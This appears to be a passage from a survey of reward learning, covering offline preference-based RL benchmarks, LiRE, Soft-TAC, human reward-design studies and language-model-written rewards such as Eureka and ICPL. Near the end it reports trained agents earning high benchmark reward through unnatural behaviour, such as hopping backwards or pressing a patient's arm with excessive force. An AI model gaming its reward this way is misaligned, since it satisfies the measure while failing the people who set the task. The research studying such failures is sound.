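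Degradation is (G − B) / (G − W), where G is the score after training on the task's own reward, and B and W are the best and worst of the scores from a constant reward, a zero reward and a random policy. Suppose training on the task's own reward leads to a score of 100, a constant reward to 95 and a zero reward to 96, while a random policy scores 10. Degradation is then (100 − 96) / (100 − 10), or 4.4%. A learned reward could hardly do better than a useless one on this task, so a high score would not show that the reward model had learned anything. Shin and colleagues looked for tasks with a degradation above 20%.

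| Dataset | Task's own reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained agent | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, partly trained agent | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20.0% |
| Merging traffic, random actions | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 | 57.7% |
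| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 87.3% |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86.3% |

Only five of the 17 datasets reached 20%, and six had a degradation of zero. The reward mattered most in the mazes, where the recordings show a ball travelling to many random targets. An agent that copies them has no reason to go to one particular target. (The fifth dataset, a kitchen task, has scores rounded to one decimal place, which is too coarse to check its 25%. The 16.7% for another kitchen task must be a mistake, because the constant reward scored higher there than the task's own.)

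A low percentage can also mean that the algorithm failed with every reward. Shin and colleagues conclude that trivial rewards often lead to expert performance on expert data. But AWR scored only about 500 on the expert HalfCheetah recordings, compared with about 4,000 on recordings of a partly trained agent, so zero degradation on the expert data doesn't show that imitation was enough. A better algorithm might have made more use of the reward.

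### The survival instinct

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested five algorithms with three wrong rewards: zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the task's own reward with its sign reversed. The study trained about 16,000 agents on D4RL and Meta-World data. On several datasets, agents trained on a wrong reward clearly beat both behavioural cloning and the policy that produced the data. In a few cases, they even beat agents trained on the task's own reward.

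The explanation is that a pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst about situations outside the recordings, so the agent tries to stay within them for as long as possible, and in many datasets it can do this only by behaving well. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the recordings the survival instinct.

Suppose the reversed reward gives a robot −0.5 for every step of hopping, rewards can't go below −1, and γ = 0.99.

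- If the robot hops forever, its return is −0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = −50.
- If it falls after ten steps, it collects −4.8 before the fall. The recordings contain nothing after that, so a fully pessimistic algorithm assumes a reward of −1 on every later step. After discounting, this adds −90.4, for a total of −95.2.

The agent therefore keeps hopping, even though the reward penalizes hopping. An agent that could act in the environment would discover that falling ends the episode with a return of −4.8, and would learn to fall. Li and colleagues created the same kind of gap in the Hopper and Walker data when they used wrong rewards. They removed the steps that marked the end of an episode, so the agents couldn't learn that falling ends it.

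The effect was weaker when the recordings contained several ways to survive. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a slow run lasts as long as a fast one, and agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. On Hopper and Walker, when the data came from a mixture of policies, agents trained on wrong rewards did worse than agents trained on the task's own reward. A more varied dataset can contain better behaviour, but the agent needs a better reward to find it.

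Li and colleagues propose measuring this bias in a dataset as

J* / (J* − J_worst),

where J* is an estimate of the best possible return and J_worst is the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100 and the worst result is 80, the bias is 5. If the worst result is 20, it is 1.25. This is a stricter test of whether the reward is irrelevant than the degradation formula, which uses the best trivial result.

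Despite these findings, researchers still use D4RL's hopping and walking recordings, as Luu and colleagues did in 2026. *OPRIDE* (2026) reports scores between 108.3 and 110.3 for different reward-learning methods on the half-expert Walker data. These scores are too close to show much about which method learns the better reward. But on the corresponding Hopper data, the scores range from 57.7 to 92.3, so the choice of method can still matter on D4RL.

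### Datasets that need a good reward

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new datasets and checked that wrong rewards failed on them. For eight Meta-World tasks, they recorded SAC agents training until the agents succeeded in roughly half of their attempts. They then used IQL to train policies on these recordings with either the task's own reward or one of the three wrong rewards that Li and colleagues used. The average success rate was 86% with the task's own reward and 10% with a reward of zero. No wrong reward led to a success rate above 26% on any task.

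Meta-World tasks do not automatically pass this test. Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards often worked on Meta-World data from scripted policies with added noise. The new recordings are harder because they also contain varied and often unsuccessful behaviour from agents that were still learning. But those agents learned from the task's own reward, so the datasets depend on an already designed reward.

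Choi and colleagues also developed a method, LiRE, that arranges segments in ranked lists instead of comparing separate pairs.

1. The program starts a list with one random segment.
2. It draws a new segment and asks the judge to compare it with one in the middle of the list.
3. If the new segment is better, the program searches the upper half of the list in the same way. If it is worse, the program searches the lower half. If the two are equal, it puts them in the same group.
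4. After 100 comparisons, it starts another list.
5. It forms every possible pair within each list and fits the reward model to those pairs.

LiRE needs at most three comparisons to place a new segment among seven groups. In the experiments, 100 comparisons ranked about 47 segments and produced about 1,100 labeled pairs. The same number of separate comparisons would have covered 200 segments but produced only 100 pairs. LiRE therefore trades some variety for more information about each segment. If A is preferred to B and B to C, the list also shows that A is preferred to C, which helps the model learn that A and C are further apart.

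LiRE also changes the preference model. Instead of the exponential form of Bradley–Terry, it uses

P(1 over 2) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂),

with rewards that are always positive. If A beats B and B beats C with a probability of 80% each, the usual model could give totals of 2.8, 1.4 and 0. The linear version could give 16, 4 and 1, which puts more distance between the best segments.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over six runs. A scripted teacher supplied the labels and reported a tie when two totals were close. The standard method fits the Bradley–Terry model to separate pairs.

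| Task | Zero reward | Standard, 500 labels | LiRE, 500 labels | LiRE, 1,000 labels | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button from above | 12 | 10 | 67 | 83 | 88 |
| Closing a box | 1 | 10 | 52 | 89 | 93 |
| Turning a dial | 16 | 50 | 79 | 77 | 75 |
| Sweeping | 0 | 80 | 78 | 76 | 98 |
| Pressing a button past a wall | 2 | 0 | 79 | 81 | 56 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 25 | 25 | 49 | 58 | 79 |
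| Opening a drawer | 26 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Pulling a lever | 1 | 51 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| Average | 10 | 40 | 75 | 83 | 86 |

On three tasks, a reward learned from 500 labels with the standard method worked no better than a reward of zero. With 1,000 labels, LiRE performed nearly as well on average as training with the task's own reward, and much better on the task of pressing the button past the wall.

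The full gain depends on both changes. With 500 labels, the standard method's average rose from 40% to 46% with ranked lists alone, to 54% with the linear model alone, and to 75% with both.

Some of the gap may come from undertraining the standard model. When Choi and colleagues trained the reward models for 5,000 passes instead of 300, the standard method rose to 57% and LiRE to 81%. (Two LiRE results in the longer test have the same average and standard deviation, so one may be a copying error.) If a pass covers every pair once, LiRE also received about 11 times as many updates per pass because of its ranked lists. Matching the number of updates would show more clearly how much the ranking itself contributes.

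The method also makes labeling harder to divide among people, because each answer determines the next comparison. Several judges could build separate lists, but they couldn't label all the pairs at once. LiRE assumes that preferences are transitive, and one mistake early in a search can put a segment in the wrong half of the list. Even so, LiRE lost less performance than the linear model on separate pairs when the researchers flipped up to 30% of the labels. A small test with human feedback used 200 labels, all from one of the researchers, and covered only one task, pressing a button. LiRE succeeded in 91% of attempts and the standard method in 38%.

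### Learning without a separate reward model

Other researchers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels. Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the idea that people judge segments by regret. With an entropy bonus of strength α, the best policy π* satisfies

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s),

where A* measures how much worse an action is than following the best policy. A segment's regret is minus the sum of these values, so the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward in the preference model:

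P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(L₁ − L₂))), where L = α Σ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t).

Suppose α and γ are both 1. In the segment the judge chose, the policy gives the two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and in the other segment it gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.20 and 0.05, so the model predicts the judge's choice with probability 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. Training makes the actions in the chosen segment more likely relative to those in the other.

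This replaces reward fitting and reinforcement learning with a single supervised training stage. It takes less computation and removes the separate reward model that a policy could exploit, but it doesn't guarantee that fewer labels will be enough. The loss also stays the same if both products shrink by the same factor. The policy could therefore shift probability to actions that aren't in the data, and it still needs some regularization to stay close to the data.

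Two other methods without a separate reward model did poorly in Choi and colleagues' tests. Inverse preference learning, by Hejna and Sadigh, learns the long-run value of actions from the labels. With 500 labels, it averaged 24% and DPPO, the method from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, averaged 15%, compared with 40% for the standard method. DPPO did beat LiRE at closing a box on a second kind of dataset, which included expert recordings. In *PAWS* (2026), DPPO averaged 13% on ten Meta-World tasks in a setting marked 50 and 14% in one marked 500, apparently the numbers of labels. Neither study includes contrastive preference learning in its scores for these methods.

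Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, make more use of the unlabeled recordings. Before using any labels, their program learns two functions, B and F. B represents each state and action as a list of numbers. F predicts which states and actions will follow if the agent pursues the task specified by a vector *z*, which usually has a few hundred numbers. The long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s* is then F(s, a, z) · z.

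The program first keeps the pretrained functions fixed and finds only *z* from the preferences. It uses the Bradley–Terry model with *z* · B₁ and *z* · B₂ in place of the segments' total rewards, where B₁ and B₂ are the average representations of the two segments. This loss is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The program then also adjusts F and B to the preferences, because general pretraining may not separate the behaviours that matter for this task.

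In the simplest version, z · B(s, a) is a linear reward on pretrained features, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as learning without a reward model. It needs fewer labels because it learns how the environment works before asking for any, and then fits only a small vector. Yang and colleagues report that it consistently beat existing offline methods, and did as well or better with substantially fewer labels. The tests covered locomotion and navigation in the DeepMind Control Suite and robotic manipulation in Adroit and Meta-World.

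*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the reward model but makes pessimism practical for neural networks. The policy is trained to outperform the recorded behaviour, while an adversary searches for a reward under which the policy scores poorly. The adversary is penalised when its reward disagrees with the fitted one about the recorded trajectories. The paper reports results comparable to the best existing methods on Choi and colleagues' datasets, so LiRE's 83% with 1,000 labels, against 86% for the task's own reward, remains a useful reference for these tasks.

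### Choosing which recordings to compare

Labels for a fixed dataset can be collected in stages. Shin and colleagues searched the recordings for pairs of segments on which several reward models disagreed, much as Christiano and colleagues had done with new behaviour. If a share *p* of the models favours the first segment, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest when the models split evenly. After each answer or batch of answers, the program updated the models and searched again.

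Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0% and training with the task's own reward gets 100%. In the small maze, oracle labels on five random pairs and five pairs chosen by disagreement led to a score of 94%, compared with 78% for random pairs alone. In the medium maze, five random pairs and ten chosen by disagreement led to 86%, compared with 72%. These averages cover only three runs, and on a measure that gives less weight to extreme runs, both methods score 91% in the medium maze. Shin and colleagues conclude that disagreement beat random selection on all five tasks they selected, but in their results for merging traffic, random selection scored higher, 110% to 89%.

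Choosing pairs by disagreement had a small advantage in Choi and colleagues' experiments, which used hundreds of labels. With 500 labels, it averaged 43%, compared with 40% for the standard method. Adding this selection rule to LiRE helped on two tasks and hurt on a third.

With a few comparisons, an agent can still learn behaviour that no single recording shows. In an open maze, a member of Shin's team taught a ball to circle anticlockwise, although the recordings contained only trips between random points. The agent joined parts of different trips into a complete circuit. Six volunteers also taught this behaviour successfully. In another test, the recordings showed random movements of a cart with a pole. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 of 200 steps in the recordings, and 111 after training on preferences.

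Pace and colleagues tested their method of querying simulated trajectories on some of the D4RL tasks that Shin and colleagues had found difficult, and on a simulation of patients with sepsis. The method consistently achieved higher returns than querying recorded trajectories and used far fewer queries. Nobody has to judge the records of real patients, either. But the simulated trajectories are only as reliable as the learned model of the environment, which may be wrong about treatments that are rare in the data.

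### Fixed datasets and online feedback

In tests by Pace and colleagues, a method that could act in the environment reached a better policy with fewer samples than either offline method. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of online feedback, because the method also gathered new experience and improved its model of the environment. A fairer test would give both agents the same access to the environment and the same number of labels, but let only one agent's judge see new behaviour.

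Experiments on fixed datasets can show whether it helps to choose later queries using earlier answers, but not whether labels on the agent's latest behaviour would correct a mistake in the reward, because the agent produces no new behaviour during training. Pessimism can also hide mistakes in the reward. A reward model that wrongly rewards hitting the block hard may do no harm if the recordings contain only gentle pushes and the algorithm stays close to them. The same model could fail once an agent trains on it with a real or simulated arm.

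## Studies of people designing rewards, and direct comparisons with preferences

Most of the experiments so far measured learned rewards against a reward that came with the benchmark. Someone facing a new task has no such reward and has to write one. User studies suggest that this is harder than it looks. In one, more than half of the trained participants wrote a reward with the wrong optimal behaviour for a small grid game. A few studies compare hand-designed and preference-based rewards directly. Preferences did fairly well in these, but none measured the human time spent on both methods.

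### An hour of reward design

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to design a reward for a simple game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

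The participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise reproduces the score exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants shaped their reward. They tried about four versions each in a one-hour session, and also chose an algorithm and its settings in that time.

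Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well as the best policy under the simple reward. It did for 83% of the rewards when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, and for 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose these numbers:

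| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away and thirst always returns ten steps after a drink. If the agent walks to the food (9 × 0.3), eats once (1), walks back hungry and thirsty (9 × −1) and drinks (0.3), its total reward is −5.0 over 20 steps. If it stays at the water, it is thirsty for only one of the 20 steps and gets 19 × 0.3 − 1 = 4.7.

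Most participants (83%) chose reward values by ranking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still gave this state a reward of 0.5, and the resulting reward function failed when the food was far away.

Comparing whole episodes would avoid this mistake, because a judge can see that one agent eats and the other never does. Comparing short clips might not avoid it, because an agent that has just eaten could look worse than one that is drinking if the clip shows it walking back to the water, hungry again and thirsty.

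### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Designers usually test a reward by training an agent on it, so they may end up with a reward that works only with the algorithm they used. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. To measure it, they trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same game and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.07 between the rankings with a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.8. For 107 rewards that participants had written, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 between pairs of algorithms.

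In one extreme case, agents trained on the same reward averaged 46 steps without hunger per episode with the DDQN algorithm and almost none with A2C. The researchers had picked this case for its large gap, and when they repeated it 30 times, the averages were about 28 and 3.

They also report that 68% of participants (15 of the 22 analyzed here) overfitted their rewards, meaning that an earlier version of the reward beat the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The required margin was only four steps per 200-step episode, and each participant had written several versions, so there were many chances to exceed it. The test also ignored which algorithm the participant had chosen. We can therefore conclude that the final rewards often transferred poorly, but not that participants had chosen badly for their own algorithm.

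In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error. This practice can affect comparisons with learned rewards. If a benchmark's reward was tuned with the same algorithm that an experiment uses, the hand-designed reward has an advantage. If the experiment uses a different algorithm, a learned reward might do better partly because the benchmark's reward doesn't suit that algorithm.

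### Designing for one environment at a time

A robot arm in a kitchen might have to balance speed against keeping away from people and vases. Changing a weight to fix its path in one kitchen can spoil its path in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, and a program then infers a common reward from them. It assumes that a designer whose true weights are θ chooses the weights θ̃ in environment *M* with probability

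P(θ̃ | θ, M) ∝ exp(β R(ξ̃; θ)).

Here ξ̃ is the path that the robot takes in *M* when it optimises θ̃, and R(ξ̃; θ) is that path's reward under the true weights θ. The constant β sets how reliable the designer is. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, except that the designer chooses among all possible weights rather than between two clips. The program multiplies these probabilities over the environments to find which true weights are plausible, and the robot plans with their average.

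The robot's path matters, not the exact reward values. If a designer gives gravel a reward of −2 in one environment and −5 in another, and the robot avoids it both times, the two rewards are consistent evidence that gravel is bad.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method on grids with 30 people and on a simulated robot arm with 60, all recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person adjusted sliders to design one reward for all the environments and a separate reward for each. On average, separate design took 51.4% less time. It also led to 69.8% less regret (the shortfall from the best path under the true reward) in new environments. Some of this improvement could have come from the inference step, but separate design still had lower regret when the researchers applied the same inference to the single reward.

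In follow-up experiments on grids, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. The reduction in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. It helped less with all five, because each environment was then as complicated as the whole problem, and with only two, because both approaches were easy.

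The participants could see the path they were supposed to produce, which let Ratner and colleagues calculate regret. But it also meant that participants didn't have to decide what they wanted, which is a difficult part of reward design and one where comparisons are supposed to help.

### Scoring a reward before training on it

Testing a reward by training an agent is slow. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) instead measures how well a reward agrees with a person's judgments of recorded behaviour. The program calculates the return of each recording, orders each pair by return, and compares the result with the person's choices:

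TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

*P* is the number of pairs that the reward and the person put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X* is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and *Y* is the number that only the person ties. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, a coefficient of 0.6 means that the reward and the person order 80% of pairs the same way.

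Suppose a person ranks four episodes of the block-pushing task from best to worst in the order shown here.

| Episode | Dense return | Sparse return |
|---|---|---|
| Block reaches the target after 30 steps | −6 | −30 |
| Block stops 6 cm short | −3.7 | −50 |
| Arm never touches the block | −10 | −50 |
| Arm pushes the block away | −14 | −50 |

The dense reward orders five of the six pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so its coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The sparse reward orders three pairs correctly and ties the other three, so its coefficient is 3/√(6 × 3) = 0.71. An untrained agent would find the sparse reward much harder to learn from, but it scores slightly higher because TAC measures only agreement with the person.

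### Eight weights for a lunar lander

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. In the simulated task, a spacecraft has to land on a pad, and its reward is a weighted sum of eight given features, such as distance from the pad, tilt and fuel use. One researcher first judged 148 pairs of recorded landings. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees then watched 15 of these pairs and adjusted the weights to match the judgments. All eleven could see each recording's return under their current weights, and six could also see the coefficient.

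Agents trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The group with the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload. The difference in landings is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but only on a one-sided test, and the individual results vary widely:

| Group | Success rate for each participant's reward |
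|---|---|
| With the coefficient | 0%, 17%, 60%, 99%, 100%, 100% |
| Without it | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 99% |

Some of the failures came from weights with the wrong sign. Two participants gave a positive weight to increases in distance from the pad, which rewards flying away, and another gave a positive weight to crashing. All three rewards led to a success rate of zero.

A high coefficient did not guarantee success either. One participant assigned 1,000 to a safe landing and nothing to the other features. This reward had a coefficient of 0.73, but agents trained on it reached the pad in only 17% of attempts, probably because they rarely landed safely by chance. Another reward had a lower coefficient, 0.62, and a success rate of 100%.

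The same study also fitted the eight weights directly to the 148 labels. It is one of the closest comparisons between writing a reward by hand and learning one, because both methods used the same features and the same person's judgments.

| How the weights were chosen | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| By hand, without the coefficient | 20% |
| By hand, with the coefficient | 63% |
| Learned with the usual cross-entropy loss | 50% |
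| Learned with a new loss, Soft-TAC | 70% |
| Weights supplied with the task | 100% |

Soft-TAC did significantly better than tuning without the coefficient, but the differences among Soft-TAC, the usual loss and tuning with the coefficient could be due to chance. The learner also had all 148 pairs, while the designers watched only 15. The well-tuned weights supplied with the task beat every other method, and were well ahead of the learned rewards and most of the rewards people wrote during the study.

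### A loss that ignores confident mistakes

The coefficient changes in jumps when two returns swap places, so a program can't improve it by following a gradient. Soft-TAC replaces the jumps with a smooth curve. For one pair, its loss is

loss = 1 − y tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns under the learned reward, and *y* is 1 if the judge preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The constant α, which the experiments set to 1, controls how sharp the curve is.

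A label that contradicts the model's prediction changes the model much more with the cross-entropy loss than with Soft-TAC. If the model gives the rejected recording a reward 5 higher than the preferred one, the gradient is 0.99 for cross-entropy but only about 0.0002 for Soft-TAC. Soft-TAC's small gradient is helpful if the label is a mistake. Muslimani and colleagues prove that wrong labels don't change the best solution as long as every pair has an error rate below one half and some available reward fits all the correct labels. The proof also requires α to approach infinity, so it doesn't directly cover the experiments.

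However, ignoring a correct label could leave an error in the model uncorrected. In the earlier example of the arm that knocks a block off the table, the model scored the bad clip 4 higher, and one new label with cross-entropy changed that substantially. With Soft-TAC, the gradient for that label would be about 0.001. A method that is less affected by mistaken labels may also be less affected by the corrections that make online feedback useful. All the experiments in this study used labels collected before training, so they don't test this.

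### Driving styles in Gran Turismo 7

Muslimani and colleagues also tried Soft-TAC in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They used 1,429 pairs of recorded drives to learn a reward for fast driving. A program, not a person, labeled the drive with the shorter lap time as the better one in each pair. They learned only the reward's weight for progress along the track and kept the other weights at their hand-designed values.

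| Reward | Progress weight | Average best lap | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed default | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Learned with cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

Soft-TAC improved on the hand-designed reward by about five seconds a lap. The cross-entropy weight stayed low because a few pairs that the model got wrong had large gradients, which cancelled out the gradients from the pairs it got right. A designer who wanted faster laps might also have tried raising the progress weight, but nobody in the study tuned it by hand.

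People ranked videos of races for aggressive and timid driving, which gave 118 pairs. The program learned two weights, one for overtaking and one for collisions. With Soft-TAC, the aggressive version set the collision penalty close to zero and raised the overtaking reward from 0.5 to 2.7. The timid version set the overtaking reward to zero and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4. The aggressive agents collided and left the track more often than agents with the default reward, but did not overtake significantly more. The timid agents drove more cautiously and finished further back. Both styles were as intended, but the feature design had already reduced the problem to learning two weights.

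The researchers gave the learner less help on the simulated robots Hopper and Reacher, where they used a neural network without prepared features. They turned people's ratings into thousands of pairs per person. On Hopper, agents trained with Soft-TAC had an average return of 1,011, well below the 2,540 for the task's own reward.

### Expert rewards against fifty raters

In Ji and Chen's experiments, rewards learned from 50 people's ratings beat expert-designed dense rewards in two visual tasks. A person's ratings produce ten data points every five seconds, which the program turns into 45 pairs. It counts a pair as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. Answering 45 separate queries would take two to four minutes at the pace of the 2017 contractors. But the 45 labels come from the same ten ratings, so they contain much less information than 45 independent answers.

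Letting 50 separate models vote worked better in both of these tasks than fitting one reward model to everyone's data, probably because different people had rated similar behaviour differently. With voting, the results were about as good using all 50 people as using only the 15 with the best scores on cognitive tests.

The comparison with the expert reward does not isolate the effect of the learned reward, because the human-guided agents trained on live ratings for ten minutes before switching to the learned reward for another 50. Training new agents from scratch on the learned reward would show how much of the advantage came from that reward.

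### A drone that flies loops

Like the backflip, an aerobatic loop should suit preference learning. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly continuous loops and then transferred the policy to a real drone. They started from Preference PPO, Lee and colleagues' version of the 2017 method, and changed the reward model to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each step. For two trajectories with total means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the predicted preference is

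P(1 over 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 76%. If both standard deviations are 0.25, it is 99.8%. The model can therefore treat the same difference as clear in one situation and doubtful in another. The method also uses several reward models, adds noise to the reward where they disagree so that the agent explores more, and regularly resets the worst model.

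With 1,000 synthetic labels, the new method reached 88.4% of the performance of an agent trained on the hand-designed reward, compared with 55.2% for Preference PPO. On a simulated walking task, the new method reached 88% and Preference PPO reached 77%. Each result is the average of three runs.

The hand-designed reward agreed with human preferences only 60.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for random answers. The 88.4% therefore measures how well the method recovers a reward that often disagrees with human preferences. How bad 60.7% is depends on which pairs people judged, because even a good reward would often disagree with them when two loops are nearly identical.

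Merk and colleagues also trained a drone policy on 1,000 labels from one person and flew a real drone with it. Human labels can therefore produce a workable acrobatic policy, but one person's taste may not match other people's.

### Language models that write the reward

A third approach is to write several rewards in code and choose among them. In Eureka (Ma et al., 2023), a language model reads the task description and the environment's source code and writes several reward functions. The program trains an agent on each one and keeps the reward whose agent scores highest on the task. The language model then receives a record of how the values of this reward's components changed during training and writes improved versions. In one run described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the best of eight rewards for pressing a button led to 89% success and the worst to none.

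Eureka needs a task score to choose the best agent. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL*, replace this score with a person's choice.

1. The language model writes six reward functions, and the program trains an agent on each.
2. A person watches videos of the six agents and picks the best and the worst.
3. The language model sees the corresponding reward functions, along with training records and the changes between earlier winners, and writes six new ones.
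4. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

Each round takes five comparisons to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the rest. Five rounds, plus four comparisons for the final choice, make 5 × 9 + 4 = 49 comparisons.

Yu and colleagues first used synthetic choices and compared the method with Preference PPO (PrefPPO in the table), PEBBLE and SURF. The table gives the best score from five experiments for five of their nine tasks.

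| Task | PrefPPO, 49 labels | PrefPPO, 15,000 labels | PEBBLE or SURF, best at any budget | Language model without feedback | ICPL, 49 | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.7 | 4.6 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| Humanoid | 0.5 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shadow robot hand | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.3 |

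ICPL did far better than the older methods, even when those methods had 15,000 labels. It also roughly matched Eureka without showing the language model any task scores. The paper reports that ICPL needed over 30 times fewer comparisons than the older methods.

Most of this advantage comes from the language model's prior knowledge. When it wrote 30 rewards without any feedback, the best one equalled or beat every older method on these five tasks. Feedback improved the results further on Ant, Humanoid and the two hands, but by much less.

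The scoring also favoured ICPL. Its score is the best of up to 150 trained agents (six agents in each of five rounds, in five experiments), while an older method's score is the best of five experiments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this selection and report that ICPL's average scores are still better. ICPL uses fewer comparisons but more environment steps, because each experiment trains 30 agents. One ICPL comparison may also take a person longer than judging two short clips, because ICPL's videos show complete trained behaviour.

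### Human choices in ICPL

Five volunteers with no experience of the tasks then made the choices on five tasks, in place of the synthetic ones. The researchers left out three tasks that the language model had solved without feedback. They also left out one in which a robot dog follows random commands, because people couldn't tell from the videos whether it was obeying them.

Human feedback improved scores by an average of 18.4% over the version without feedback, and synthetic feedback improved them by 27.4%. Much of both averages comes from a quadcopter task whose scores are so close to zero that a tiny change looks like an improvement of more than 50%. Without that task, the averages are 8.7% for human feedback and 21.1% for synthetic feedback. On Humanoid and the Allegro hand, human feedback improved the score by only about 1%.

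Two more volunteers taught a humanoid to jump like a person, a task with no existing reward. Early agents tended to lift one leg and push off with the other, while later ones bent both legs and lowered the upper body first. A clear majority of human evaluators preferred the resulting jump to the one from the version without feedback. This is stronger evidence that human choices help than the small gains on the other tasks, because a language model can write plausible code for "jump" without any information about which jump looks natural.

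### High scores for strange behaviour

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six methods that use language models to design rewards. It also tests 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped, including giving the language model a summary of the feedback. Most methods performed similarly, and later rounds of revision brought smaller gains, probably because the language model mainly adjusted the weights in its reward.

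Two of the paper's authors then watched the trained agents and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. Their completion ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on Meta-World and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Nine of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot rock in place or hop while facing backwards earned comparable rewards.

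These rewards came with the benchmark, so a preference learner whose oracle used them could learn to reward the same strange movements. Human judges would probably reject the hopping, but they would miss some problems because force and torque are hard to see in a video. In a simulated care task, an agent scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

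The two raters agreed more about completion (a correlation of 0.83) than about naturalness (0.54). Because there were only two raters, both involved in the research, the study can reveal obvious failures but is weak evidence of what people in general would prefer.

### Which human time the studies counted

| Study | Time spent designing by hand | Time spent giving preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues | One-hour sessions | No preference condition |
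| Ratner and colleagues | Timed for both ways of designing | No preference condition |
| Muslimani and colleagues, lunar lander | About 50 adjustments without the coefficient and 44 with it, but no hours | 148 labels, but no hours |
| Ji and Chen | Not given for the expert reward | Ten minutes per person for each of the two tasks, with 50 people |
| Merk and colleagues | Not part of the performance comparison | 1,000 labels |
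| Yu and colleagues | Not part of the comparison | 49 comparisons |
| *A Bird's-Eye View* | Language models wrote the rewards | People only rated the finished agents |

At three to five seconds each, the drone's 1,000 labels would take 50 to 83 minutes, about as long as one of Booth and colleagues' design sessions. These similar times don't show that the two methods take the same effort, because the drone researchers also had to build the simulator and tune the learning method, and the grid game is a much simpler task.

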